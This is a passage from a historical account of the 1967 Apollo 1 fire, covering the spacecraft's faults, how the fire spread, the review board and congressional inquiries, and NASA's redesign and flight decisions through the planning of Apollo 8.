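NASA witnesses told the Senate committee that Phillips's findings had nothing to do with the accident. Brooke and Percy were not convinced, pointing out that spacecraft 012 had been on the production line during the review and that nobody had found exactly what started the fire. They did not say that the review had identified the cause. The table supports the two senators on the state of the spacecraft, but NASA's witnesses were right that Phillips had not written about a cabin fire.

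The craft needed many repairs in Florida. In October a crewed test in an altitude chamber, which reproduces the thin air of high altitude, stopped at a simulated 13,000 feet because a transistor failed. Another stopped because of an oxygen regulator failure, which engineers traced to the regulator's design. The environmental control unit, which supplied the crew's oxygen and cooled the cabin, went back to the factory twice. Its coolant, a mixture of water and glycol, leaked or spilled six times.

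The coolant could corrode wiring, and once its water evaporated, it left a residue that would conduct electricity and burn. The records show that it wet the wiring only once, and technicians cleaned it up. The board found no real evidence that coolant started the fire.

By the end of December the spacecraft seemed to be in good shape. Phillips had closed most of the open items at a review on December 21. The backup crew then ran a full altitude test on December 29 and 30. Every system worked normally, and the crew told the engineers they were satisfied. In January NASA moved the spacecraft to the launch pad for a flight scheduled for February 21.

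### What was known about fire in oxygen

American crews had breathed pure oxygen in flight since the one-man Mercury missions. A single gas kept the equipment simple. Mixing in nitrogen or helium would have reduced the risk of fire, but the spacecraft would have needed reliable controls to keep the mixture right, and a sudden loss of pressure could have given the crew the bends.

In 1964 Emmanuel Roth of the Lovelace Foundation, a medical research institute, published a survey for NASA of the literature on cabin atmospheres. He warned that most fabrics, including some that were supposed to be flameproof, would burn violently in pure oxygen, and advised against putting combustible material in the cabin. That same year Frank Hendel, a scientist on North American's Apollo staff, published an article describing a fire hazard "especially great on the launching pad". He added that nobody yet had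 a way to fight a fire in pure oxygen.

*Moonport* lists oxygen fires before Apollo 1 at an Air Force base in Texas and a Navy diving unit in Washington, both in 1965, and at a company test facility in California, which had one each in 1964, 1965 and 1966.

Astronauts had thought about fire too, but mainly about fire in space. Frank Borman, who commanded Gemini 7 and later sat on the review board, told senators in April 1967 that his crew had studied it closely before flying. They had planned to take off their spacesuits in orbit, which would leave them without their best protection. A crew in suits can put out a fire in orbit by letting the oxygen out of the cabin. This doesn't work on the ground, where there is air outside. In *Apollo Accident*, the U.S. Senate's record of the hearings, Borman admitted that he and his colleagues had not thought enough about fire in ground tests.

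The astronauts had asked for 45 changes to the early command module, and North American had made 39 of them. The other six, including the only major one, a new hatch, would go into later spacecraft. The astronauts had wanted the hatch mainly to make it easier to do spacewalks and to leave the craft after landing, and less for safety.

### A test that nobody classed as hazardous

NASA planned to run spacecraft 012 through a simulated countdown and flight on January 27, 1967, on top of its unfueled Saturn IB rocket. Near the end of this "plugs-out test", technicians would pull out the cables that connected the spacecraft to the ground, to show that it could work on its own.

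NASA's rules routinely classed a test as hazardous if it involved a fueled vehicle, certain dangerous propellants, very cold liquids, high-pressure tanks, live explosives or an altitude chamber. The list did not cover what was inside the cabin, and the plugs-out test did not qualify as hazardous. In the autumn NASA had filled the same spacecraft with pure oxygen at about the same pressure and treated the work as hazardous, but only because the spacecraft was in an altitude chamber.

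The review board called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and found that the organizations responsible for planning and running the test, and for its safety, had failed to identify it as hazardous. As a result, the launch center had no fire, rescue or medical teams standing by at the pad, and neither the crew nor the technicians had a procedure for a fire inside the cabin. The gas masks near the spacecraft were made for toxic fumes and were little use in thick smoke.

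In September the crew had asked for an escape drill at the end of the plugs-out test. They wanted it because a later rehearsal would use a fully fueled rocket, which NASA did class as hazardous.

Preparations for the test were poor. NASA and North American had approved the written procedure on December 13, but the people running the test received a 209-page revision at 5:30 p.m. on January 26, the evening before. Four more pages arrived at 10 a.m. the next day, two hours after technicians switched on the power and started work. Rules also required officials from NASA and the company to complete and sign a constraint list, which covered everything that had to be settled before a test could start. They agreed aloud to go ahead but did not sign the list.

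Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee climbed in at about 1 p.m. Grissom noticed a smell like sour milk, and the countdown stopped for more than an hour while technicians took a sample. Investigators later found that the smell had nothing to do with the fire. At 2:45 technicians began to fill the closed cabin with oxygen, raising the pressure to 16.7 pounds per square inch, 2 pounds more than the air outside. According to Faget, in *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA used the extra pressure to check the cabin for leaks. In orbit the cabin would have held oxygen at only 5 pounds.

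That afternoon the ground stations had trouble hearing the crew and each other, and nobody could switch off a live microphone on Grissom's side. At 6:20 p.m. the test conductors stopped the countdown, with ten minutes left before the simulated launch, to fix the communications problems. Eleven minutes later one of the crew reported a fire.

### How the fire burned

Investigators never proved what started the fire. The most likely cause is an electrical arc low on the left side of the cabin, near the environmental control unit. About ten seconds before the crew reported the fire, instruments recorded a brief disturbance in the electrical supply, consistent with a short circuit. A power cable in that area ran under the sharp edge of a small metal door. The cable's Teflon insulation resisted fire well but was soft enough for a metal edge to press or rub through. The fire destroyed the cable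 and the edge of the door, along with any proof that this had happened. Circuit breakers would not have helped, because they act too slowly to stop an arc.

Once something was alight, the cabin's atmosphere made it burn very fast. Ordinary air at sea level is about 21 percent oxygen, which contributes about 3.1 of its 14.7 pounds of pressure per square inch. The cabin held oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, more than five times as much. It also held almost no nitrogen, which in ordinary air absorbs a good part of a flame's heat without burning, so far more of the heat went into the next piece of material. Engineers had chosen Teflon after tests in which bundles of wire melted without starting a lasting fire, but the result described in NASA's report on the accident was for oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, less than a third of the pressure on the pad.

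The cabin contained a lot of flammable material, including foam pads. Technicians had fitted nylon nets to keep dropped tools and loose parts out of the equipment, and strips of Velcro so that the crew could stick things to the walls. The nets and Velcro ran along the cabin with no gaps that would stop a fire from spreading. Tests after the accident showed that flames travelled along the surface of Velcro and the edges of the nets much faster than they burned through the material. The nets also dripped burning nylon, which started new fires.

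Before the accident, engineers had mostly judged flammability by burning small samples in a laboratory. Floyd Thompson, the director of NASA's Langley center and chairman of the review board, told senators that these tests didn't account for how the materials were arranged. NASA's Houston center built a full-size copy of the cabin and set fire to it for the board. That fire closely matched the real one in timing and pressure, and the board concluded that tests on small samples could mislead.

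The fire burned slowly for the first few seconds, partly because the aluminum structure absorbed heat. Seven seconds after the crew's first report, flames were climbing the left wall and spreading across the ceiling, quickly heating the oxygen in the sealed cabin. The pressure of a roughly fixed amount of gas in a closed space rises in proportion to its absolute temperature, so an average temperature of about 240°C could have raised the cabin's pressure from 16.7 to 29 pounds per square inch (psi). The builders had designed the cabin to hold about 13 psi more than the pressure outside. It burst about 15 seconds after the first report, at 29 psi or more.

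The rising pressure also held the hatch shut. The command module had three hatches, and the innermost opened inward, so gas in the cabin pressed it against its frame. Before the fire, the cabin pressure was already 2 pounds per square inch higher than the pressure outside, which put almost 300 pounds of force on each square foot of hatch. Just before the cabin burst, the force was about 2,000 pounds per square foot, too much for anyone to pull the hatch open. Grissom was supposed to let the pressure out first through a valve on his left, but the flames were in the way. The valve was so small that the board estimated opening it would have delayed the rupture by less than a second.

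White seems to have tried to follow the escape procedure. Investigators found his harness still buckled, as the procedure required, and witnesses watching the hatch window on television saw movement that suggested he was reaching for the handle. Even without the pressure, opening the hatches took at least 90 seconds.

NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch like the ones on its earlier spacecraft but rejected it because the crew might open it by accident in space. Grissom had already lost his Mercury spacecraft after its explosive hatch blew early, according to *Tragedy and Recovery*, an account of the fire and its aftermath. Designers then stopped using explosive hatches.

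After the cabin burst, the gas rushing out pulled flames across the floor from left to right. Within seconds the fire used up most of the oxygen and began to produce thick smoke and carbon monoxide. The board estimated that the air inside was lethal about 25 seconds after the crew's first report. The three men died from breathing toxic gas.

The burst threw flames into the rooms around the spacecraft, and some technicians thought the spacecraft was exploding and ran. They came back with fire extinguishers, and five of them took turns working on the three hatches, mostly by touch, going out for air when they could no longer breathe. Opening all three took about five minutes. Doctors estimated that the crew could be revived only within about four minutes of losing consciousness, and concluded that the men were beyond help by the time the hatches were open. The first firemen arrived eight or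 nine minutes after the fire was reported.

### Haste or habit?

In *Murder on Pad 34*, Eric Bergaust accused NASA of putting speed above safety. *Tragedy and Recovery* responds by citing an interview from a few weeks before the fire, in which Grissom accepted the risk of the work and hoped that an accident would not delay the program. This is a weak reply, because an astronaut's willingness to take risks is not evidence of whether his managers were rushing.

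North American shipped the spacecraft unfinished, and its engineers were still changing it in Florida. The test procedure arrived the night before the test, which took place 25 days before the planned launch. The writer Kelly Giblin counts it among NASA's failings that designing the spacecraft while building it hurt quality control.

Webb said something similar to the Senate committee in November 1967. He said the redesigned cabin used some knowledge that NASA had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example was the removal of combustible material. It isn't clear whether he meant that NASA knew how to do this before the fire or learned it afterward. If he meant that NASA knew before, this is the most direct admission on record that the schedule kept a fire risk in the cabin.

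But much of the disorder on the day did not cause the fire. The board found that neither the communications trouble nor the late procedure had contributed, although the procedure's lateness had kept people from learning what they were supposed to do. A signature on the constraint list would probably have changed nothing, since none of the people who would have signed it thought the oxygen was a problem.

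NASA also accepted delays for dangers it recognized. After technicians found an unexplained leak of about five drops of coolant, NASA sent the whole environmental control unit back to the factory and postponed the launch. When Mueller wrote to Atwood in December 1965, the flight was due in October 1966, and by the day of the fire it had slipped four months. Borman testified that in almost five years at Houston he had never seen anyone overlook or put off a problem they had identified as a risk to a crew. He was defending colleagues and could speak only for what he had seen, but the returned unit is hard to explain if managers cared only about the date.

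Habit explains the use of pure oxygen better than schedule pressure does. NASA had tested and flown Mercury with pure oxygen, and Shepard flew before Kennedy announced any deadline. Borman put NASA's testing experience at more than 3,000 hours. In one case a light bulb had broken and exposed its glowing filament to the oxygen without starting a fire. The board concluded that six years of successful flights had made people less alert, and the Senate committee blamed overconfidence and complacency.

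This experience was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. NASA had pressurized spacecraft 012 with oxygen to above outside air pressure four times before, for a total of 6 hours and 15 minutes, without a fire. By the same formula that applies to rocket flights, four runs without a fire can't rule out an average of one fire in every two runs. The Mercury and Gemini tests added many more hours, but in cabins with different materials and wiring.

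The designers had also relied on a single defense, which was to remove everything that could start a fire. They believed they had done so, and therefore worried less about the fuel and the oxygen. The same belief influenced the decisions to leave out a quick-opening hatch and a fire extinguisher. Tom Alexander wrote in *Fortune* in July 1969, in a passage that *Source Notes* quotes, that NASA had in effect approved the basic fault by overlooking it. North American's poor work may have caused the spark, but NASA had accepted a cabin in which one spark could kill the crew.

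Thompson told senators that his board had found no direct connection between the program's management and the accident. He explained that the board had started from the burned spacecraft and worked outward, looking at management only where it seemed to bear on what had gone wrong. An investigation like that is good at finding a bad cable but much less likely to find out why nobody had time to check it, so the board's finding does not rule out schedule pressure as a contributing cause.

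If the schedule contributed to the fire, it was most likely through the wiring. Rushed and constantly revised work makes cable damage more likely, and the board found many examples of poor installation. But nobody can show that a damaged cable started the fire, or that haste caused the damage. A later launch date would not by itself have changed the oxygen, the pressure or the hatch, because nobody was asking to change them for safety reasons before the flight.

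An inspection before the test might have reduced the amount of flammable material in the spacecraft. Houston had stricter rules than North American about how close such material could be to possible sources of ignition, and its inspectors had a substantial amount removed when they walked through the spacecraft at the factory. More may have gone in afterward. The inspectors were due to return within days of January 27, in time for the flight, but nobody had thought they needed to do so before the test.

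## The investigation and the changes it brought, 1967 to 1968

NASA already had a rule for investigating its own failures. The *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board to the Administrator* (1967) reprints an April 1966 instruction that let the deputy administrator open an inquiry separate from the program office's own and staff it with "appropriate NASA officials". Seamans, who was deputy administrator by 1967, used the rule on the evening of the fire. He and Webb chose Thompson as chairman, whose Langley center did research for Apollo but did not manage the program.

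In his memorandum, Seamans told the board to find the probable cause of the accident and to consider anything else related to it, including "design, procedures, organization, and management". The board reported to Webb, who had to approve the release of its final report.

### Who sat on the board

Seamans first named nine members to the review board, and two left within a week. Frank Long, a vice president of Cornell University, was the only one who worked for neither the government nor an Apollo contractor. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, he asked to leave when he realized the job was full-time. Robert Van Dolah, an explosives expert at the federal Bureau of Mines, took his place. George Jeffs, North American's chief engineer for Apollo, became a consultant instead of a member. Seamans gave no reason in writing, but Jeffs would have been judging his own company's spacecraft.

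That left eight members, six of them from NASA. Thompson set up 21 panels to do the detailed work and had a board member monitor each one.

| Member | Job in January 1967 | Part in Apollo | Panels monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floyd Thompson | Director of Langley | No management role | Medical analysis |
| Frank Borman | Astronaut | Due to command the third crewed flight | Disassembly; emergency provisions on the ground; fire emergencies in flight |
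| Max Faget | Head of engineering in Houston | Gave the program technical support | Sequence of events; materials; special tests; integration |
| George White | Apollo reliability and quality chief in Washington | Had earlier headed command module development there | Test environments; design reviews; historical data |
| John Williams | Head of spacecraft operations in Florida | Prepared spacecraft for launch | Configuration; test procedures; service module |
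| Barton Geer | Engineer at Langley | No management role | Fractures; administration; safety of the investigation |
| Charles Strang | Air Force missile safety chief | None | Witness statements; security; final report |
| Robert Van Dolah | Research director, Bureau of Mines | None | Origin and spread of the fire |

Borman, Faget, White and Williams all worked on Apollo, and together they monitored 13 of the 21 panels. Some were checking work close to their own. Williams oversaw the review of test procedures, although his staff had prepared spacecraft 012 for the test.

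The panels were even closer to the program. People from Houston, which managed the spacecraft, chaired 15 of them, staff from the Florida center chaired five, and an Air Force officer chaired the one that assembled the final report. William Bland of Houston led the panel on materials, which studied why the cabin had burned so easily. He had already helped to answer a warning about fire. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric had warned Shea that a spacecraft might catch fire on the ground, and Shea enclosed Bland's comments on the warning in his reply that December.

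The physical investigation was careful. North American sent a nearly identical command module, spacecraft 014, to Florida, where technicians practiced removing each part from it before touching the same part in the burned one. The board set aside samples for two outside laboratories to test. By late February, 1,500 people were supporting the work, 900 of them from industry and universities.

The board dated its report April 5, 68 days after the fire, but its members kept correcting drafts until noon on April 8. They delivered the report, almost 3,000 pages long, to Webb the next day, a Sunday. A House subcommittee began questioning the board on Monday morning, before some of the appendices had reached Webb.

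### Could NASA judge itself?

Many reporters argued that the full story would never come out, because most of the board worked for NASA. Webb answered that Apollo was so complicated that only people who already knew it could investigate it properly. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences said the board's review was objective and cited its criticisms of NASA as proof.

The Apollo 204 Review Board's findings on the spacecraft and the test support the committee. The board wrote that NASA had neither established nor observed adequate safety precautions. It listed faults in the cooling system, the wiring and the quality control, and concluded that "their continuation would imperil any future Apollo operations". All eight members agreed to every finding. Time reported that Webb was surprised by how severe the report was but did not dispute it.

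North American objected to the report's use of the word "chronic" for the coolant leaks and doubted that the board's recommended vibration test of a complete spacecraft was worth the expense. In May, Thompson had four board members study the company's comments, and they advised against withdrawing or changing anything. The company could not get the report softened, though the four members were reviewing their own work.

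The board was much gentler about management. It found that program management problems had led "in some cases" to a poor response to changing requirements, and recommended that the organizations involved understand their responsibilities better. Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked Thompson where the main weakness in NASA's management lay. He replied, in a letter printed in a later appendix to NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board to the Administrator*, that the overall organization was sound, and that if any level had failed to see and correct the faults, it was "the design and layout engineering level". This put more of the blame on the engineers who laid out the wiring than on the managers who had accepted the spacecraft with work unfinished.

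Thompson also explained that the board had not thought management analysis was part of its job, and that such an analysis would have taken several more months. He was right about the time, but Seamans's memorandum had listed organization and management among the things to consider. Four of the board's members worked in the organization that Mueller ran, so a study of management would have required them to judge their own superiors. The charge of partiality is mostly unfounded for the board's work on the hardware, but it has merit for the board's failure to study management.

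The board did listen to at least one insider with a grievance, Thomas Baron, a North American quality inspector in Florida. Baron had leaked his criticisms to reporters, and the company had fired him on January 5. He gave the board a 275-page document alleging poor workmanship, weak inspections, lax safety and missing records. Some company officials later told Congress that about half of his charges were well grounded. Baron also said that a colleague knew exactly what had caused the fire, but his credibility suffered when the colleague denied knowing anything about it.

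### What Congress found out

NASA asked the leaders of its congressional committees to wait until the board had finished. The House subcommittee did so, but the Senate committee met behind closed doors on February 7. Its leaders then published the transcript, which helped to calm the press.

The most damaging discovery came from outside the board's work, when Senator Walter Mondale asked NASA's witnesses about a "Phillips report" on February 27. The witnesses were Webb, Seamans, Mueller and Charles Berry, the medical director. Mondale later quoted some of their replies, including "I know of no unusual General Phillips report." Webb at first denied that the report existed. He may well have believed this, but Mueller had written to Atwood about the review's findings 14 months earlier.

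Atwood was no more forthcoming at first. In April he told the House subcommittee that Phillips had not given his company a copy of any report. On May 4, in testimony that the U.S. Senate published, he described how Phillips's team had briefed him on its findings and recommendations in December 1965. By then Congress had obtained the document from an unofficial source. NASA and the company still argued that it was a set of notes, not a report. Mondale counted at least ten places in the text that refer to it as a report.

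Mondale believed the witnesses had tried to mislead the committee. If Webb really did not know about the findings, the problem was different and arguably more serious. His own program director had concluded that the company building the spacecraft was badly managed, and neither the headquarters staff nor Webb's scouts had made sure he knew.

The New York Times joked that NASA stood for "Never a Straight Answer". According to *The Apollo Spacecraft*, Webb drew much of the anger onto himself, intentionally or not, and so spared both the agency and the Johnson administration.

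The Senate committee published its report on January 30, 1968. It concluded that neither the technical nor the managerial work had been done with the care the program required. The committee called the target date essential to efficient management, because without one the program would take more and more time and money, but said safety must come first even if that meant missing target dates.

Three senators added separate views, although none dissented from the report. Brooke and Percy wanted the committee to be clearer about the deadline. They wrote that "under no circumstances must the Apollo target date of 1969 be considered immutable", and that a landing in the 1970s would be neither a political nor a technical disaster. They also proposed that NASA tell Congress when any large contract, such as one worth more than $20 million, had a projected cost overrun of 15 percent, repeated failures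 to meet major deadlines, or trouble serious enough to need an exceptional review. Under the last rule, Congress would have learned of the Phillips review in 1965.

Mondale was harsher, accusing NASA of "swamping Congress with engineering details and starving it for policy and management information". He said he knew of no sign that the agency meant to change.

### What the accident cost

In May 1967 Mueller expected the first crewed flight to be about a year late. The redesign was a much larger job than anyone had estimated, and by January 1968 the Senate committee put the delay at 17 or 18 months.

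NASA's estimate of the total program cost rose from $22.718 billion in 1966 to $23.190 billion in May 1967, an increase of $472 million, or about 2 percent. Most of the increase came from stretching out the launch schedule. It was small compared with the roughly $1.3 billion that a year's delay could have added by Mueller's reasoning.

The most likely explanation is that much of the program was not held up by the command module. The lunar module, the Saturn V, the guidance computers and the flight simulators were all behind schedule, and the delay gave them time to catch up. But NASA also gave Congress the $472 million figure early, when it still expected to fly in March 1968.

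The widows of the three astronauts sued North American for negligence, and in 1972 the company settled with them for a total of $650,000.

The United States could also have lost the race because of the delay. NZPA-Reuter's *Apollo Disaster*, a news report of April 10, 1967, suggested that the spacecraft's defects might already have lost it. Two weeks later the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute lines of his new spacecraft, Soyuz 1, tangled on landing, and the Soviet program had to reassess its plans. This eased the pressure of the race on NASA, though nobody there could have counted on it.

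### Rebuilding the cabin

NASA decided that crews would fly only in the Block II command module, which already included many of the improvements the board wanted. In mid-April Gilruth sent Borman to Downey with a small team that could approve contract changes on the spot. The changes to the cabin mainly addressed technical faults.

A single hatch that opened outward replaced the command module's inner and outer hatches, which had trapped the crew. Atwood told senators that the new hatch would open in less than five seconds, compared with at least 90 for the old ones. Cabin pressure had helped to seal the old inner hatch but would push the new one open, so the new one needed a stronger structure and complicated latches, which made it heavier. Engineers could accept the extra weight because they redesigned the parachutes to carry a heavier craft, which gave them a margin of 1,000 pounds.

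The hatch helped only on the ground. The board pointed out that a crew in space has nowhere else to go, so controlling what could burn mattered more. The Senate committee called the control of flammable materials the most significant improvement to come out of the accident. Engineers examined every ounce of nonmetallic material in the command module and removed much of it. They also rerouted the wiring and gave it better insulation.

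The replacement materials caused new problems. In an account that Apollo Explorer reproduces, Low described an insulating coating that would not burn but soaked up moisture and then conducted electricity, so his engineers had to invent another. Glass cloth replaced the nylon outer layer of the spacesuits, but it wore away and shed fibers that made the astronauts itch until the engineers found a coating for it. Grumman, which built the lunar module, made similar substitutions. These and its other changes added three or four months to deliveries that were already late.

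The materials problem was also a management fault, because nobody had controlled what went into the cabin or where. Even after the fire, NASA accepted exceptions. Late in 1967 Gilruth and North American's managers found that about 23 meters of cable in spacecraft 101, the first that would carry a crew, might be flammable. Because replacing it could have damaged the wiring around it, they left it in place and wrapped one bundle in protective material. The next few spacecraft were less complete, so they decided to take the cables out and wrap them, which would take no more than five days.

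NASA's earlier reliance on small samples was a technical fault, which it corrected with full-scale burn tests. In September 1967 it set up a Flammability Board under Gilruth to direct the tests. *Race with the Decade* counts 38 tests by January 7, 1968, and two more series followed.

The tests showed that the engineers could control a fire in pure oxygen at the 5 pounds per square inch used in space, but not at the 16 used on the launch pad. Many people wanted a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen for the whole flight, but that would have meant rebuilding the spacecraft to hold sea-level pressure. Faget also feared that a faulty control could fill the cabin with nitrogen, and that the crew would become drowsy and die without noticing it.

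Faget solved the problem by using the mixture only at launch, with 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen at 16.2 pounds per square inch. Oxygen then contributed 9.7 pounds of that pressure, about two-fifths less than the 16.7 in spacecraft 012. This was still three times as much as in ordinary air, so the mixture worked only together with the new materials.

The mixture also had to suit the crew. As the rocket climbed, the cabin vented gas until its pressure fell to about 5 pounds per square inch. If the mixture had stayed the same, oxygen would have supplied 3 pounds of that, almost exactly what people breathe at sea level. The spacecraft then added pure oxygen to replace the nitrogen. More nitrogen at the start would have put the crew at risk of the bends as the pressure fell, and less would have raised the fire risk on the pad. The Flammability Board recommended the mixture, which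 needed no changes to the spacecraft's structure, on March 4, 1968, and Mueller's certification board accepted it three days later.

### Who could stop what

NASA's first procedural change was to classify every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. Support crews now had to train for emergencies, and the pad had to have suitable firefighting and rescue equipment. This corrected the management mistake that had left the pad unprepared in January 1967.

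The personnel changes addressed both a management fault and a political need. In April 1967 Low took over the spacecraft program from Shea, and William Bergen, formerly of the Martin Company, replaced Harrison Storms as head of North American's space division. North American also gave each spacecraft its own manager and appointed an assistant program manager responsible only for safety. *Chariots for Apollo* attributes the top-level changes directly to the charges of negligence. Those changes would have helped Webb and Atwood in Congress whether or not they improved management.

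Low's change control board addressed the management fault most directly. Shea's earlier board had not stopped North American from making extensive changes to spacecraft 012 after delivering it. From June 1967, Low's board met every Friday at noon and often continued well into the night. Its members included Faget for engineering, the heads of flight operations and of the astronauts, a doctor, a scientist, and managers from North American and Grumman. Scott Simpkinson, who had directed the dismantling of the burned command module, also sat on the board as Low's assistant for flight safety.

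Low announced most of his decisions on the spot, in front of the people who most disagreed with them. The board could stop a change, and it reviewed all hardware changes proposed after a spacecraft left the factory. But it could not stop a launch, and Low, who made the decisions, was also responsible for delivering the spacecraft on time.

The other new groups could only advise, as the materials board learned when it questioned the cable in spacecraft 101. A Crew Safety Review Board, which first met in March 1968 under John Hodge of Houston, looked for hazards that more specialized groups might miss between the crew's boarding and the end of the launch phase.

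NASA also set up flight safety offices, separate from the program offices, in Washington and at the field centers to review design, manufacturing, testing and flights. This addressed a management fault, since safety staff had previously reported to the people who kept the schedule. Jerome Lederer, who had led an aviation safety foundation for 20 years, became safety director for manned space flight. According to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2007), he introduced a policy of rewarding people who admitted mistakes instead of punishing them. The Senate committee described the offices as independent reviewers but did not mention any authority to halt a test or a flight.

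Congress also wanted outside review, and in August 1967 it created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in *Public Law 90-67* (1967), the act that authorized NASA's programs for the coming year. The panel was the closest Apollo came to permanent independent review. It mainly met a political need, because the hearings had left many members of Congress unwilling to rely on NASA's assurances.

According to the text NASA quotes, the panel's duties were to review the safety studies and operations plans "that are referred to it", advise the Administrator on hazards and safety standards, and do whatever else the Administrator asked. It could not stop work, and the wording gave it no right to choose its own subjects. It also reported to the head of the agency, so it did not solve the problem that had angered Mondale.

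## Deciding when to fly, 1967 to 1969

No American flew in space for more than 20 months after the fire, but NASA kept launching rockets without crews. On November 4, 1967, Mueller released a schedule of 11 flights for the next two years, four of them uncrewed. According to NASA, the first landing attempt would come on the ninth Saturn V at the earliest, late in 1969, and a serious failure on any earlier flight could make the program miss its deadline.

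### Two flights of the Moon rocket

The first Saturn V flew five days later, on November 9, as Apollo 4, in a successful all-up test. The rocket shook lengthwise with about a tenth of the force of gravity, less than the quarter NASA had allowed for Gemini crews. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, carrying dead weight in place of the lunar module probably reduced the shaking.

On January 22, 1968, Apollo 5 tested a lunar module in Earth orbit without a crew. The module's descent engine shut off too soon because programmers had set the computer too cautiously, but Phillips judged in *The Shakedown Cruises* that the flight had proved the craft's structure and operation. Two months later NASA's managers cancelled the second uncrewed lunar module flight, so the next lunar module to fly would carry astronauts.

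Apollo 6, the second Saturn V, launched on April 4. Within two minutes, the whole rocket began to bounce along its length, an effect engineers called pogo, and it kept bouncing for about 30 seconds. Mueller later explained it to Congress by comparing the propellant pipes to organ pipes and the rocket's structure to a tuning fork. An engine's thrust always varies a little. If it varies at the natural frequency of the pipes and the structure, the shaking disturbs the flow of propellant, which makes the thrust vary more. Two of the five engines had also been tuned to the same frequency by mistake. Apollo 6 carried a test article with the shape and weight of a real lunar module, so it was a more realistic test than Apollo 4.

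While the rocket was shaking, more than three square meters of skin came off the adapter, the section that would house the lunar module. Then an engine on the second stage failed, and two seconds later a healthy one shut down because somebody had crossed the wires that carried the shutdown commands. NASA's configuration management should have caught this mistake but did not. The rocket still reached orbit, but the third stage's engine, which would have to restart to send a crew to the Moon, did not restart.

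At the launch site Mueller called the flight "a good job all around". He later told Congress that it would "have to be defined as a failure", according to *Moonport*. Von Braun said, "With three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon", though he thought a crew would probably have survived.

### Putting a crew on the third rocket

Twenty days after Apollo 6, on April 24, Phillips recommended that the next Saturn V carry a crew. Mueller's schedule had called for a third uncrewed flight. Webb approved the change on April 27, on the condition that the flight would carry no crew if engineers could not fix the rocket in time.

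Phillips believed the engineers understood what had gone wrong, but they had not yet proved that any of the repairs worked. Marshall had asked Houston whether a crew could have tolerated the vibration, because if so, the next flight could carry astronauts even without a fix. Low answered that no crew could. In late April, months before the tests were finished, the Senate's space committee reported that NASA had identified the faults quickly and was correcting them.

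Ground testing had hidden the cause of the engine failures. The thin fuel line to each upper-stage engine's igniter included a flexible metal bellows. On the ground, the very cold line collected frost and liquid air, which damped its vibration, but in space there is no air to form them. When engineers tested eight of the lines in a vacuum at Rocketdyne, the engine's maker, all eight broke at the bellows, according to NASA, and the engineers removed it. The tests gave much better evidence than a flight could have, because the engineers could reproduce the fault whenever they liked and then see whether a new line survived.

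Pogo was harder to fix. At one point, about 1,000 engineers from government and industry were working on it. The proposed fix was to put helium gas into the liquid-oxygen lines as a shock absorber, but it made the vibration worse in four of the first six engine tests in California. Marshall tried the same idea and saw no vibration. The engineers finally decided to fill cavities in the existing valves with helium because this approach needed few new parts, and Phillips accepted the solution on July 15. In August they successfully test-fired a first stage with the helium system and a second stage with the new fuel lines.

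A stage bolted to a test stand does not move like a complete rocket in flight, so the engineers also depended on mathematical models. Low still counted "the earliest possible Pogo flight" among the benefits of launching in December, when astronauts would be aboard for the first flight test of the repair.

After Apollo 6, Houston had also started work on a sensor that would show a crew how badly the rocket was shaking. On August 17 Low asked Phillips to cancel it, because Marshall was confident in the fix for the shaking and nobody had worked out what reading would justify an abort. Phillips agreed a week later. The lack of an abort threshold was a good reason to cancel, since a crew that didn't know how to act on a warning might have aborted a sound flight.

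### The ladder of missions

By late 1967 NASA had labeled the steps leading to a landing A through G. Each step would test something the next one depended on.

| Step | What it would test | What NASA flew |
|---|---|---|
| A | Saturn V and command module, no crew | Apollo 4 and Apollo 6 |
| B | Lunar module, no crew | Apollo 5; second flight cancelled |
| C | Command module with a crew, low Earth orbit | Apollo 7 |
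| C′ (added August 1968) | Command module with a crew, lunar orbit, no lunar module | Apollo 8 |
| D | Both craft with a crew, low Earth orbit | Apollo 9 |
| E | Both craft, high Earth orbit | Dropped |
| F | Both craft, lunar orbit | Apollo 10 |
| G | Landing | Apollo 11 |

The D mission was supposed to be the first crewed flight of the Saturn V, but it needed a lunar module. Its assigned module, LM-3, reached Florida on June 14, 1968, and inspectors found more than 100 faults, many of them major. A month later the head of reliability in Washington still listed 19 problem areas, including corrosion, windows and wiring, according to *Tastes of Triumph*. On August 7 the certification board declared that LM-3 would be safe for a crew once workers finished the open items. By then Low expected this to take until mid-March 1969.

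The command module for the same flight was in excellent shape. NASA would therefore have a rocket and a command module ready in December but no lunar module until spring. Waiting would lose about three months, and flying the command module alone around the Earth would mostly repeat Apollo 7. Since July, Low had been thinking about sending it to the Moon without a lunar module, and on August 7 he asked Christopher Kraft, who ran flight operations in Houston, whether that was possible.

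### Low's proposal

Kraft told Low on the morning of August 9 that a flight to lunar orbit could be done. Gilruth liked the idea, and so did Donald Slayton, who assigned the crews. By 2:30 that afternoon the four of them were meeting in Alabama with von Braun, Debus and Phillips. Low told the group that flying to lunar orbit in December might be the only way to meet the deadline. Nobody objected, and they agreed to keep the plan secret under the name "Sam's Budget Exercise".

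They met again in Washington on August 14 with Thomas Paine, a former General Electric executive who had replaced Seamans as deputy administrator. Paine reminded them that they had recently been unsure whether the rocket should carry a crew. He then asked each of the others for an opinion in front of the group, and all 12 were in favor. Slayton called the flight the only chance of reaching the Moon before the end of 1969, though Gilruth thought it "may not be the only way", according to Low's notes in *Exploring the Unknown*, a collection of program documents.

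Low's figures support Gilruth. The schedule Low issued on August 20 spaced the later launches exactly ten weeks apart. If NASA had waited for LM-3 and flown D in mid-March, followed by E, F and G at that pace, the first landing attempt would have come around October 11, 1969, and a second just before Christmas. NASA could still have met the deadline, but with almost no room for a failure.

### Was it the Soviets?

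Borman, who commanded Apollo 8, believed the flight was an answer to the Soviet Union. In his 1988 autobiography he recalled Slayton telling him that the CIA had just learned of a Soviet plan to fly around the Moon before the end of 1968. In an October 1968 memo, the CIA's science chief described the likely Apollo 8 flight as a result of his analysts' briefings to NASA.

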